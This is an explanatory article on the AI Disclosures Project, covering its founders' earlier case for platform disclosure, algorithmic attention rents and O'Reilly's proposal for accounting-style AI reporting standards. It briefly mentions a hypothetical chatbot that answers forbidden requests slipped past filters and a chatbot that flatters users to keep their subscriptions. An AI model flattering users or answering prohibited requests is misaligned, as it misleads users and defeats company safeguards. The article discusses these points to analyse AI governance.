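# The AI Disclosures Project: how Tim O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss founded it at the Social Science Research Council

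## Who founded the AI Disclosures Project, and what had they worked on before?

The AI Disclosures Project is a small research programme on the governance of artificial intelligence. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, and Ilan Strauss, an economist, started it in 2024 at the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) in New York and moved it elsewhere in early 2026. They began with the idea that AI companies should report the measures they use to run their products, much as companies already report their finances.

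Before founding the AI Disclosures Project, O'Reilly and Strauss spent about three years making a similar case about Google, Amazon and the other large internet platforms. They later asked AI companies for much of what they had first asked of those firms.

O'Reilly founded and runs O'Reilly Media, which publishes technical books and sells online training. As the Rockefeller Foundation notes in an August 2023 interview with him, he is best known outside publishing for popularising the terms "open source", for software whose code anyone may read and modify, and "Web 2.0", for the generation of websites built on their users' contributions. In his book *WTF?* (2017), he argues, among other things, that financial markets steer companies much as an algorithm steers a platform.

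According to his CV, Strauss earned a doctorate in economics from the New School for Social Research in New York in 2020, taught macroeconomics for years at New York University and Rice University, and consulted for the African Development Bank and the UN's trade and development body. The papers he lists from before 2021 are about investment, trade and labour markets, many of them in Africa, and his work on platforms came later.

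Mariana Mazzucato, an economist who founded and directs the Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose at University College London (UCL), was the link between O'Reilly and Strauss. In September 2018 O'Reilly reviewed her book *The Value of Everything*, which asks which activities create value and which only extract it. He writes in *AI, Algorithms, Antitrust, and the Economy*, an annotated list of his own writings, that he and Mazzucato began working together some time after that review. In 2019 he attended a meeting on the future of AI at Bellagio, the Rockefeller Foundation's conference centre in Italy. In the foundation's interview he calls Mazzucato a "fellow Bellagio attendee" and recounts how they asked what economic rents look like in digital markets, wrote about the need for better disclosure, and turned both ideas into a research proposal, which the philanthropic firm Omidyar funded.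 He does not say that they drafted the proposal at Bellagio or that they attended the same meeting.

By October 2020 O'Reilly was a visiting professor at Mazzucato's institute, where he was leading research on what he called "rent-seeking algorithms". Strauss joined as a research associate in May 2021 and headed the institute's digital economy research from June 2022 until May 2024.

### What companies have to report

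Disclosure is information that a company publishes or gives to a regulator about how it runs its business or products, either by choice or because the law requires it. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the securities markets, sets disclosure requirements for companies whose shares the public can buy. Most of these companies must file an annual report with the SEC on Form 10-K.

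*How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, by the SEC's Office of Investor Education and Advocacy, goes through the form's fixed order item by item. The company describes its business and main products, lists its most significant risks, comments on the year's results in its own words, and presents its financial statements. Those statements must follow Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP), the detailed US rules for what financial reports must contain and how to measure each item. An independent accountant audits the statements, and the chief executive and chief financial officer certify the report. The SEC reviews filings but does not vouch for their accuracy.

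Operating metrics are the non-financial measures a company uses to run a product, such as how many people use it, how often it makes errors, or what share of its search results is paid for. Companies do publish some of them. The SEC issued guidance on disclosing them in January 2020, but according to the law firm Mintz, in *SEC Guidance on Key Performance Indicators and Metrics in MD&A* (2020), it reminded companies of a duty to disclose whatever they themselves believe is necessary for understanding their results. Companies therefore have a good deal of discretion over what to disclose.

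### The case against the 10-K

Strauss, O'Reilly, Mazzucato and their UCL colleague Josh Ryan-Collins criticized this arrangement in a 2021 report, *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Dragons*. The report argues that 10-K rules, in the words of its subtitle, "help Big Tech conceal market power and expand platform dominance". Mazzucato and Strauss restated the argument in *Big Tech must stop hiding*, which The Jordan Times carried in 2022.

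The first concerns free products, which a platform typically offers to attract users while it earns money elsewhere, from advertisers or from a subscription sold alongside. A report organized around profit and loss has no obvious place for a product without a price, however many people use it. The companies sometimes mention user numbers when discussing quarterly earnings with investors, but they do not report them systematically in the 10-K, where errors have heavier legal consequences.

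The other half of the problem is that companies can merge products in their accounts. US accounting rules require a diversified company to divide its results into "operating segments" and report separately any segment that makes up 10 per cent or more of its total revenue, profit or assets. But the company has wide discretion over what counts as a segment. Apple defines its segments by geography, so it doesn't have to reveal what the App Store earns. Mazzucato and Strauss also point out that at a very large company, a business with sales above $20 billion can fall below the 10 per cent threshold.

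Google Maps, for example, was one of at least nine products from Alphabet, Google's parent company, with more than a billion monthly users when Mazzucato and Strauss wrote. In its 2024 results, Alphabet divided Google's advertising revenue into three lines: $198.1 billion from "Google Search & other", $36.1 billion from YouTube ads and $30.4 billion from its network of outside sites. It reported another $40.3 billion from subscriptions, platforms and devices. Maps, Gmail and the Chrome browser have no lines of their own, so any revenue from Maps is included somewhere in these broader categories. The four lines total about $305 billion, so a segment could take in $30 billion a year and still not meet the revenue test.

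User numbers are no easier to find. Alphabet's 10-K for 2025 names Maps in a single sentence with Android, Chrome, Gmail, its AI product Gemini and several others, and credits them all with "broad and growing adoption". Alphabet does count users, and its letter to shareholders for the same year reported over 750 million monthly users for the Gemini app and over 2 billion for the AI summaries in its search results. A company that chooses which figures to announce will tend to choose flattering ones, and it can drop a figure when it no longer is.

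According to the Jordan Times article, competition authorities need the same information as investors. To judge a firm's market power, they have to compare its prices with its costs and capital spending, which they cannot do for one product when the accounts combine it with others. A free product has no price to examine. Its importance lies in its user base, which a company can use to bring its next product into a new market, as Microsoft could with Word and its workplace chat program Teams. Without routinely disclosed figures, investigators start from scratch in each case and rely on whistleblowers, court documents and outside estimates of web traffic.

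Under the report's remedy, companies would have to disclose operating information for any product above a certain number of monthly users, whether or not it made money, and detailed financial information for any product with at least $5 billion in annual revenue. Apple's AirPods and Microsoft's cloud service Azure would both have met the revenue threshold.

Two years later the same four authors took the proposal to an academic readership. Mazzucato, Strauss and colleagues (2023), in *Regulating Big Tech*, published in the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy*, asked for four mandatory disclosures:

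- the operating metrics that a platform uses internally, such as monthly active users;
- its free products, which profit-and-loss reporting misses;
- its "monetization" processes, meaning how it makes money from users' data and attention;
- results product by product, through tighter segment rules.

The duty would fall first on digital "gatekeepers", the platforms that other businesses cannot avoid, and later on all digital platforms. The third item is the most original of the four. An account of monetisation would show a regulator how the free side of the business connects to the side that pays, whereas a user count only measures a product's size.

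Georgiev (2026), a specialist in securities law, supports part of this diagnosis in *Disclosure as a Corporate Governance Tool*. He observes that companies judge whether a fact is "material" (roughly, whether a reasonable investor would care about it) relative to their own size. The very largest companies can therefore lawfully leave out facts that are enormous in absolute terms, a problem he calls "too big to disclose".

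The claim about cost is weaker. Mazzucato and Strauss wrote that mandatory disclosure would not burden companies, because they already collect the data. That addresses the expense of gathering the data but not the harm of showing it to competitors. Georgiev answers the second concern better, arguing that one firm's lost advantage is largely another firm's gain, so society loses much less than the company does. But he also describes a side effect that is directly relevant to the UCL proposal. Segment reporting follows what a company's top decision-maker reviews, so a firm may be tempted to keep information about a line of business from its chief executive to avoid reporting it. A rule that covers "internally used" metrics seems open to the same trick. Platforms will keep counting their users, but they might well stop compiling numbers that only embarrass them.

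The SEC, however, has been moving toward lighter reporting requirements. In May 2026 it proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly and applying the full requirements to fewer companies.

### Algorithmic attention rents

In its disclosure proposals, the UCL group set out what platforms should report. It also needed to explain what the platforms were doing that made this reporting necessary, and that explanation became the theory of algorithmic attention rents.

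In economics, a rent is income that someone collects by controlling a scarce resource rather than by producing anything, as a landowner does from tenant farmers. Online, the scarce resource is attention, because a shop may list millions of products but a shopper looks at only one screen of them. Algorithmic attention rents are the profits a platform earns by using its control over what users see to favour results that pay it over results that serve users best.

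O'Reilly described most of the mechanism in a 2019 essay for the business site Quartz. He explained that Google ranked its ordinary, or "organic", results using hundreds of signals about what a searcher would find most useful. These included which sites linked to a page, what words those links used, and whether people who clicked on it came straight back to try another result, but not whether anyone had paid. Amazon similarly ranked products by reviews, sales and the seller's description, with the most popular first. Both systems pooled the judgements of millions of users, so suppliers with good products or information could be seen for free.

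Google then enlarged the block of advertisements at the top of its results page and removed the background tint that had set it apart. O'Reilly cites studies by the Dutch search consultant Eduard Blacquière, which found that the chance of a click on the first organic result fell from over 40 per cent in 2010 to under 20 per cent in 2014. On Amazon, O'Reilly searched for the best science fiction books and got a page of "featured" titles that he identified as paid placements. Merchants now had to buy the places near the top that they had once earned, which O'Reilly called "a kind of tax" on them.

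The Google figures are only suggestive. Over the same period, Google began answering many questions directly on the results page, which also draws clicks away from the first organic link. O'Reilly concedes that these answers are often helpful. He also says that about 6 per cent of Google results pages carry any advertising, and that he is not necessarily alleging anti-competitive intent.

Rock, Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato ran a cleaner test on Amazon's marketplace in *Behind the Clicks* (2024). They took the three most-clicked products from each of more than 2,000 product searches and estimated how far price, quality and position on the screen accounted for each product's clicks. Position mattered a great deal once they adjusted it to reflect how prominent each place on the screen is. The most-clicked advertisements were on average 17 per cent more expensive than the most-clicked organic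 results, and one-third less relevant. Users also responded less to price and relevance in the five most prominent positions, typically four of them advertisements, than they did further down. The theory predicts this, because a platform can sell the top positions if people click on whatever appears there.

Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato (2024) argue that such an arrangement could last because online shoppers face far more products than they can compare and rely on the platform's ranking to decide for them. Shoppers may therefore keep clicking inferior results without ever learning what they missed. Many economists and competition lawyers would doubt this. The usual objection is that "competition is just a click away", so a platform that fills its pages with poor results should lose its customers to a better one. *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents*, the 2024 paper, replies that this objection assumes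 shoppers have perfect information.

*Behind the Clicks* only partly supports that reply, because it measured clicks within Amazon rather than whether customers bought anything or stayed. O'Reilly conceded in 2019 that Amazon was nearly always the cheaper place to shop. Perhaps both sides are partly right. Customers may put up with worse results because the platform still beats the alternatives, and the platform may be able to degrade its results until that advantage runs out. If so, competition limits the rent without removing it.

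Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2025) later looked for the same forces in social media, but their results are less conclusive. In *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, they used earnings on Patreon, a site where fans pay creators directly, as a proxy for how much attention creators get on platforms such as YouTube and Instagram. Across most platforms, earnings grew more concentrated among the top creators between 2018 and 2024. Recommendation algorithms are a plausible cause, but Strauss and his coauthors allow that differences in what audiences will pay may matter just as much.

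### Reporting before the market matures

After two years of the AI Disclosures Project, O'Reilly wrote that the financial results of search and social media companies show when they turned against their users, but that neither regulators nor the public can see the changes in operating metrics behind it. No one outside the companies had kept a record of what the products were like when they were good. O'Reilly and Strauss concluded that it was too late to get such a record for search and social media, but they hoped to get AI companies to report operating metrics early, while governments were still willing to regulate.

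O'Reilly had already sketched this in a spring 2023 essay proposing an equivalent of GAAP for AI, and he repeated it to the Rockefeller Foundation that August. He told the foundation that the first regulations should increase understanding, starting with the metrics AI companies already use to manage their systems. He also admitted that nobody yet knew what form attention rents would take in AI services. That uncertainty makes early reporting more valuable, since a baseline is hard to reconstruct afterwards, but it also makes it harder to decide what companies should report. With hindsight, one would ask search companies to report the share of the screen given to ads, but in 2023 nobody could say with much confidence what the equivalent number for a chatbot would be.

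## What did O'Reilly's 2023 essay argue, and does the argument hold?

O'Reilly proposed a GAAP for AI in *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (2023), an essay on Radar, his company's blog. The AI Disclosures Project grew out of that essay.

O'Reilly lists the essay under April 14, 2023, in the archive of his own writings, and the blogger Stephen Arnold quoted long passages of it on April 20 in ArnoldIT's *AI Legislation* (2023). The copy on the Radar site is wrongly dated June 15, probably because the site re-dated it when it published a follow-up that day. O'Reilly also wrongly gives June in *One Year Later* (2025), a repost of his essay on accounting standards. The essay therefore came out about three weeks after the open letter it answers.

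That letter was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared protocols to make such systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". O'Reilly doubted that anyone could foresee the harms well enough. He asked whether an "assembly line pause" in 1908 would have helped anyone anticipate what mass production would do to society. He preferred to build institutions that could watch the technology as it developed.

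The two proposals overlap more than the essay suggests. The letter also asks for new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems, and auditing and certification. Its signatories wanted development to wait for this oversight, whereas O'Reilly wanted to base the oversight on what companies were already doing. A pause in 1908 might not have revealed how the car would change cities, but Ford's production figures wouldn't have revealed it either, so his example also counts against his own proposal.

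### From merchants' ledgers to AI metrics

By 2023 dozens of organisations had published principles for AI, but O'Reilly argues that these are too vague for anyone to check a company against them. "Avoid unfair bias" does not specify what a company should do when its system is less accurate for some skin colours, and "Maintain user privacy" does not specify when it may collect images of faces from surveillance cameras. Information from companies comes out irregularly, through research papers, earnings calls or whistleblowers, so outsiders can hardly compare one year with the next.

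O'Reilly argues that finance solved a similar problem. If accounting rules required only that a company accurately reflect its financial condition, every company would decide for itself what that meant. Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP) prevent this because a private non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), specifies the contents of a report in "excruciating detail", which gives the SEC and auditors a definite standard to check against. O'Reilly wanted AI to have its own standards body, regulators and auditors, and suggested calling the standards "Generally Accepted AI Principles".

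He then turns to accounting, which medieval merchants developed to keep track of their own ventures and other businesses adopted because it was useful. He infers that AI regulation should likewise start from the tools companies use to manage their systems. In 2023 these included training models on human ratings of their answers, "red teaming" (having testers try to make a model misbehave), filtering what models produce, and collecting data on how people use them. Regulators could see very little of this. O'Reilly asks the companies to agree on a set of operating metrics, report them regularly to regulators and the public, and revise them as practice improves. Regulators would then make the reporting compulsory. He warns that regulators who write rules without this knowledge may "hallucinate" as language models do, filling the gaps with plausible but impractical ideas.

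He departs from the financial model in a few places. Disclosure would probably have to cover companies much smaller than publicly traded ones. Quarterly and annual reports would be too slow on their own, so he endorses AI safety researcher Heather Frase's proposal for a public ledger of incidents involving language models, and adds rapid information sharing like that used in anti-spam systems.

He also suggests testing by outside laboratories. His precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the fire and electrical safety of products. Manufacturers don't have to seek its certificate, but many do because buyers trust it. The essay moves rather quickly between this kind of testing and financial auditing, which is a different service. An auditor attests that a report is accurate, but an accurate report can describe an unsafe product.

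### One metric from dashboard to audit

The essay has no worked example, so this one is hypothetical. Suppose two companies each track how often their chatbot answers requests that company policy says it should refuse, such as requests for instructions to make a poison.

Company A runs 10,000 ordinary conversations a week through an automatic filter, which flags 500 forbidden requests. Its chatbot answers 10 of them, or 2 per cent. Company B has its red team write 2,000 difficult prompts, and its chatbot answers 300, or 15 per cent. Each company's engineers can use their own rate to spot problems, since a sudden rise after an update means something broke. But the two rates can't be compared, and Company B may well have the safer product, because its prompts came from experts trying to break the chatbot while Company A's came from ordinary users.

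A standards body would have to decide which requests count as forbidden, whether a partial answer counts as an answer, who grades the answers, and which version of the model to test. It might ask for two rates, one from real conversations and another from a shared set of test prompts. The regulator would decide which companies must report, how often, and what happens to those that report falsely.

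The auditor then rereads Company A's 10,000 logged conversations and finds another 500 forbidden requests that the filter missed. The chatbot answered 90 of those, so the true rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10 per cent, five times what the company reported. This gap can arise without anyone at Company A lying, because a request disguised well enough to get past the filter will often get past the chatbot too.

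The example supports O'Reilly on one point, since an outsider would have struggled to design this metric without knowing how the companies work. But outsiders had to do a good deal of work to make the number worth comparing.

### Objections and replies

Companies may measure the wrong things, and O'Reilly gives a good reason to expect this in his follow-up, *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023). He borrows the novelist Charlie Stross's description of corporations as "slow AIs" whose overriding command is to increase profit, and predicts that the AI systems they build will inherit that goal. If so, many of the numbers managers track will be about growth and revenue.

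The April essay concedes something similar. Peter Norvig of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who reviewed a draft, distinguished a system's user from the people it affects and from society. When software recommends whether to release a defendant on bail, the user is the judge, but the accused, the victim and their families all have a stake, and society bears the effects of mass incarceration. A vendor has an obvious reason to measure the judge's satisfaction. The essay also cites the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who noted that harms to society require a longer view and broader measurement than companies usually undertake.

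O'Reilly could answer that a metric built for profit is still worth seeing, as the advertising share of a search page would have been, and that regulators could add other metrics as they learned more. He partly supports this by calling for metrics that "explicitly aim" for good social outcomes, but he never reconciles that with starting from what companies already measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI developers, would let auditors define their own metrics and criteria as well as check the company's. That seems better than relying on either the company or the auditors alone.

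Arnold objected that self-regulation fails, citing the $1.1 billion in penalties that 16 Wall Street firms paid for breaking record-keeping rules. His objection partly misreads the essay, because O'Reilly wanted the reporting to be compulsory. But companies would still write the first draft of the standard, and they would have a strong incentive to choose numbers that make them look good.

AI also has no common unit like money, which lets an accountant add the value of a warehouse to that of a patent and compare the total with the company's debts. Nobody can combine a rate of forbidden answers with an energy bill or a count of privacy complaints in this way. Even the rate of forbidden answers in the chatbot example might give equal weight to a request for a poison recipe and a request for a dirty joke.

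The obvious reply is that people can compare numbers without adding them up, provided everyone defines them the same way. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of how much AI developers disclose, offers some support. As its researchers gave companies more specific instructions, the companies' disclosures became more standardised. The index also shows that voluntary disclosure is unreliable. Of the six companies it scored in all three editions, the top two in 2023 were the bottom two in 2025, although some of the index's questions changed.

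But measuring a model's behaviour in a standard form is harder than describing a practice in one, and on this point the critics have been right so far. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that auditors still lack robust metrics and standards, and O'Reilly and Strauss admitted in 2025 that their search for a standard language had made little progress at first.

O'Reilly also writes that accounting systems "were not imposed from without", which is true of bookkeeping but not of public reporting. *Auditing of AI* (2024) recounts that in 1844 Britain's Parliament required company directors to issue audited financial statements to investors. The United States imposed the obligation after the 1929 stock market crash, through the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934.

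O'Reilly tells the American part of this story in his later essay on accounting. After the crash, a private body, the American Institute of Accountants, proposed the term "generally accepted accounting principles" and standardised methods that businesses had used for centuries. Congress required regular, truthful reporting but left the details to the accountants, who centralised the work in the FASB only in 1973.

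This fuller history supports his proposal better than the short version in the April essay, because it combines companies' own methods with legal compulsion. But it weakens his claim that disclosure is in AI companies' own interest, since Congress probably would not have needed two statutes if public companies had seen disclosure that way. The accountants could also draw on centuries of settled practice, while AI companies in 2023 had a few years of fast-changing practices.

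A company may also gain by flattering its published figures, whereas a merchant who falsifies his private ledger mostly fools himself. Internal metrics may be honest partly because no outsider sees them, and they lose that protection when they are published. Auditors are supposed to restore that protection, but the companies they check usually choose and pay them, so Brundage and colleagues want safeguards against companies shopping for a friendly auditor.

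Legal scholars have a broader complaint about disclosure itself. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) surveyed research on loan terms, medical consent, contract small print and other fields, and concluded that compulsory disclosure regularly fails to improve people's decisions. To succeed, it needs lawmakers to ask for the right facts, companies to present them properly, and people to read, understand and use them, and these rarely all happen together. Even a good form can get lost among the others. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) describes a mortgage form that a US agency carefully redesigned and successfully tested, but that borrowers receive in a stack of at least fifty.

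O'Reilly's proposal escapes much of this criticism because its disclosures would be read mainly by regulators and auditors, while Ben-Shahar and Schneider aim their conclusion at attempts to inform "unsophisticated decision makers". They also allow that hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows seem to have made restaurants cleaner, so disclosure can change how the business making it behaves. But Ben-Shahar counts the Securities Act of 1933 among the mandates he attacks, and says that expert intermediaries don't need mandated disclosure for their work. That seems wrong for AI, because an outside expert can test a chatbot but can't see the company's log of its failures unless the company hands it over.

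Eric Orts, a professor at the Wharton School, replies in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that audited accounts probably reduce fraud and help investors and governments take companies to court for lying. In *TMI?*, Bubb (2015) argues for dropping any general presumption against disclosure and testing which rules work. In 2023 there was no evidence of what works for AI operating metrics, because the reporting system O'Reilly wanted did not exist.

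Ananny and Crawford raise a different problem in *Seeing without knowing*. People can see inside a system without understanding it or being able to govern it, and exposure may change nothing if nobody has the power to act on it. *Transparent to whom?* similarly concludes that no one can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience.

O'Reilly calls disclosure a "first step" and identifies regulators and auditors as its audience, but he says little about what they should do when a company reports poor results. In finance, investors who dislike a company's results can sell their shares. If a company reports that its chatbot answers 10 per cent of forbidden requests, nothing comparable follows automatically. Customers or insurers might react, or a regulator might set a maximum, but a maximum would be a safety rule and no longer just a disclosure rule.

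O'Reilly exempts some decisions from his own method. He borrows Jeff Bezos's term "one way door" for a choice that is very hard to undo, and gives the example of the spread of small language models that run on a laptop. For such decisions, he accepts that regulation may have to come from outside the industry and run ahead of its practice. This concession is larger than its place near the end of the essay suggests. The pause letter's signatories feared losing control of AI altogether, so much of their disagreement with O'Reilly is about how many of AI's risks are irreversible.

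He also wrote that AI systems, "for now, at least", do what they are told, and that the public mainly needs to know what they are being told. If a model departs from its instructions, a report on those instructions is less informative, and tests of its behavior matter more.

### The articles that followed

O'Reilly added detail to the proposal over the following year. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, he suggested "datasheets" and "model cards" as a possible first draft of the standards. Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and their coauthors had devised these structured documents, which describe training data and a model's performance and risks, respectively. He also changed the standards' name to "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles", a name the project later adopted, and said that technology companies could not write them alone.

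*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) went further than the April essay by proposing mandatory registration. Developers of large models would have to give the government a confidential description of each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, and deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal. O'Reilly wrote the article with Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which published it in July 2023.

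A government can use a registry to learn who is building what, but not how the product behaves from month to month, and the public would see little of this information. Cuéllar and O'Reilly later collaborated on *AI Model Registries* (2024), a longer report that develops the idea.

In *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI*, O'Reilly (2023) praised the order President Biden issued in October 2023. He welcomed its requirement that developers disclose red-teaming results but wanted them to disclose much more. The items he listed give the best idea of what he meant by operating metrics. They include forbidden uses and how the company enforces its bans, attempts to hijack a model through its inputs, usage by geography, and new risks that appear after release. He also asked for training data sources, complaint procedures and energy use.

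After reading the full order, he added a far less positive update. The disclosure rules applied only to future models trained with far more computing power than any existing one, so they would not cover ChatGPT. The registry proposal had the same weakness to a lesser degree, since its threshold was to be set "near and slightly above" GPT-4's capabilities.

By April 2024 O'Reilly was writing about AI with Strauss, Mazzucato and Rock, his coauthors from the Amazon research. *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* (2024), published in The Conversation, argued that nobody can predict most effects of a new technology, but that one kind of risk is knowable in advance, namely that a company's way of making money will conflict with what is good for society. This partly answers the worry about measuring the wrong things, because regulators would know to look first at how an AI product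 earns its revenue.

Their evidence came from older platforms. They suggested that mandatory reporting of advertising load and other operating metrics might have helped stop Facebook from exploiting its users' privacy, which is plausible but impossible to check. Amazon, whose search results were their main example, replied that the research "misrepresents and overstates the limited data it uses".

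### The laws now in force

Current law gives O'Reilly part of what he asked for. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission has also ordered common technical standards, but *Can AI be Auditable?* notes that the Act does not require independent audits of all AI systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework every year, according to the EA Crux Project's *Model Registries*, and report serious incidents to the state, though not in a public ledger. It requires no outside audit and puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, whereas O'Reilly wanted smaller companies covered too. Neither law sets a common list of operating metrics for companies to report at regular intervals,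 and nobody has yet written an equivalent of GAAP for AI. US federal policy is less demanding. A December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, according to RadarFirst's *What the New White House AI Executive Order Means for U.S. Companies* (2025), and a June 2026 order only asks developers to share models with the government before release, according to Thompson (2026), in *June EO a 'Continuation' of White House Approach to AI, Lawyer Says*.

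## How was the project set up at the SSRC, and what became of its mission?

O'Reilly and Strauss set up the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an independent American non-profit that brings together researchers, policymakers and philanthropic funders. According to the SSRC's *About Us* page, scholarly associations for economics, sociology, political science and statistics founded it in 1923, and anthropologists, historians and psychologists joined within two years.

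The SSRC could receive grants for the project, gave it offices in New York, and published its working papers. When the Sloan Foundation (2024), an American funder of research, backed the project, it made the grant to the SSRC and named Strauss as the investigator. The founders do not seem to have explained publicly why they chose the SSRC over a university or a think tank. One guess is that these practical benefits were reason enough.

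The founders also date the start differently. O'Reilly puts it in "early 2024", when Strauss was still at UCL. Strauss became programme director at the SSRC that June. The SSRC announced the project on July 18, 2024, and Social Science Space, a news site owned by the publisher Sage, reported it the next day. On August 28, 2025, Strauss wrote in the AI Disclosures Project's *Year One* that the project was one year old, which would put its founding in late August 2024.

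These dates are compatible if O'Reilly was remembering when the two began planning and Strauss was counting loosely from either the launch or August 2024, when the project's grants began. The project formally began in June, when Strauss was appointed, or in July, when it was announced.

### The mission at launch

In its short announcement, the SSRC promised "best practices for firms' disclosures about their uses of AI models". It gave its reasons on a longer programme page, where it criticised AI governance for concentrating on what models can do, on stopping bad actors from misusing them, and on the security of high-risk fields, while neglecting the risks that arise from how companies "compete for market share and profits".

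Competition could lead a company to rush out a product to gain users while the market is young, then exploit those users once it dominates. It could also lead a company to spend too little on fixing a risk it has identified. For example, a company might know that its chatbot flatters people, but also that flattered people keep their subscriptions. A test of the model's capabilities wouldn't reveal that conflict. O'Reilly later compared focusing only on model safety to inspecting cars at the factory and ignoring how people drive them.

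The project's own research gives this complaint some support. Strauss writes in *Year One* that the team analysed thousands of papers on AI and found widespread neglect of risks that appear after release, including flattery, persuasion and problems in healthcare. But this is evidence about what researchers study, and competition and consumer protection authorities can pursue commercial harms whether or not AI researchers write about them. The gap in governance may therefore be smaller than the gap in the literature.

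The plan was to find out what AI companies measure and how they use those measurements, learn from the companies "that are acting responsibly", and turn their best practices into a framework for disclosure and auditing. That framework could become the basis for "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles". The SSRC also argued that companies had a reason to cooperate, because standard AI reports would increase trust in AI and make it easier to sell, just as standard financial reports had helped securities markets grow.

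The name in O'Reilly's April 2023 essay did not include the word "Management". Adding it shifts attention from the AI system to the company running it, which suits his interest in operating metrics. It also distinguishes the proposal from the vague lists of "AI principles" he had criticised.

Social Science Space's *New SSRC Project Aims to Develop AI Principles for Private Sector* (2024) presented this reliance on business practice as an alternative to imposing principles from above. To know which companies are acting responsibly, however, the researchers would need much of the information that the disclosures are supposed to provide. They could start with what companies volunteer, but the companies that talk most about safety aren't necessarily the safest.

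### A disclosure that does something

By March 2025 O'Reilly was using the word "disclosure" in a different sense, and he explained the change in the AI Disclosures Project's *Disclosures. I do not think that word means what you think it means* (2025). Legislators in 15 US states had recently considered at least 40 measures on AI disclosures or disclaimers. These did not satisfy the project, because most only required a warning that AI had made something or that a person was talking to a machine. O'Reilly compared these warnings to ingredient labels on food, "sometimes useful, but barely scratching the surface".

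O'Reilly found a broader model in computer networks. A protocol is an agreed set of rules that systems use to exchange information, and he argues that every protocol is also a system of disclosures. His clearest example, from a 2026 essay, is opening a web page.

The browser sends the server a request using HTTP, the web's basic protocol. The request includes a "user-agent" string, a line of text identifying the program making the request. A server can respond differently to a graphical browser such as Chrome than to curl, a tool that programmers run by typing commands. The browser's disclosure changes what the server does, without anyone having to file a report or wait for a regulator to read it. O'Reilly calls this kind of disclosure "functional", as opposed to merely informational.

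O'Reilly then applies the comparison to older forms of regulation. Accounting standards are a protocol for communication between companies and their auditors, banks, investors and tax authorities. Road signs are a slower protocol. They tell drivers the speed limit and give the police a basis for fining them. Protocols also create places where someone can monitor activity. Banks look for fraud on their payment networks, and email services filter spam. O'Reilly thinks AI regulators should look for similar places, although he admits that these are still emerging.

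This is a useful way to think about disclosure, but the browser example has a weakness. A programmer can easily set curl to send Chrome's user-agent string, and the server has no simple way of knowing. HTTP has no equivalent of the auditors who deal with false statements in accounting.

A protocol also carries only what the two systems need from each other, which may leave out what the public needs to know. O'Reilly gives the example of ChatGPT showing a user a panel from Booking.com instead of one from Airbnb. Both companies' software could follow the same protocol perfectly without anyone outside OpenAI learning who chose Booking.com, or why. OpenAI denies that commercial considerations play a part, which O'Reilly finds "hard to take at face value". This is the old problem of attention rents, and solving it would still take an operating metric or an audit.

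The March 2025 essay also contains the best available explanation of why the project did not go straight to writing a standard. O'Reilly argues that successful disclosure systems evolve from simple ones. In the early years of networking, European telephone monopolies and most governments backed OSI, an elaborate set of standards. It lost to the internet's much simpler protocols, which a loose community of researchers tested by building things that worked. O'Reilly concludes that AI disclosures should likewise begin with a minimal set that can grow.

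He then says it is "too early to standardize" the reporting of AI operating metrics, though elsewhere in the essay he says the time to establish rules for disclosing them "is now". These views are compatible, since a government could order companies to report before anyone had settled the format. But O'Reilly had complained in 2023 about reports without a common format, so the essay is hard to reconcile with his original proposal.

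### From protocols to market design

When Strauss reviewed the first year in August 2025, he described the mission as building "healthy AI markets". He wanted newcomers to be able to enter these markets without asking permission, and thought the markets would need open protocols and "auditable telemetry". Telemetry is the logs and measurements that software produces as it runs.

The telemetry half is close to the original idea. Strauss wanted governments to use the records companies already keep as a basis for confidential third-party audits. The project had also tried to measure from outside the companies, using a dataset of real conversations with AI systems. The team estimated an "attribution gap", the difference between the number of relevant websites a system consulted for an answer and the number it cited. They found large gaps for Google's Gemini and for Perplexity, an AI search company,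 but OpenAI's logs were harder to inspect. Outsiders could therefore produce a useful estimate only as far as each company's records allowed.

The protocol half was newer and centred on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced as a common way to connect AI models to outside data and tools. In July 2025 the project published an article arguing that MCP could spread power more widely by letting people move their data between AI services. O'Reilly later wrote that the chatbot business had looked like a race to become the next Windows, with a single winner, until MCP made it look more like the web. This contrast seems too strong, because although a shared protocol makes it easier to switch suppliers, Google still came to dominate search on the open web, as O'Reilly had acknowledged in his March essay.

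In the same 2026 essay, he admits that the plan to get operating metrics into AI regulation early failed because "that window was very short". He doesn't say when the window closed or whether a particular bill might have succeeded. He calls the failure "productive" because it made them look for other ways to influence companies.

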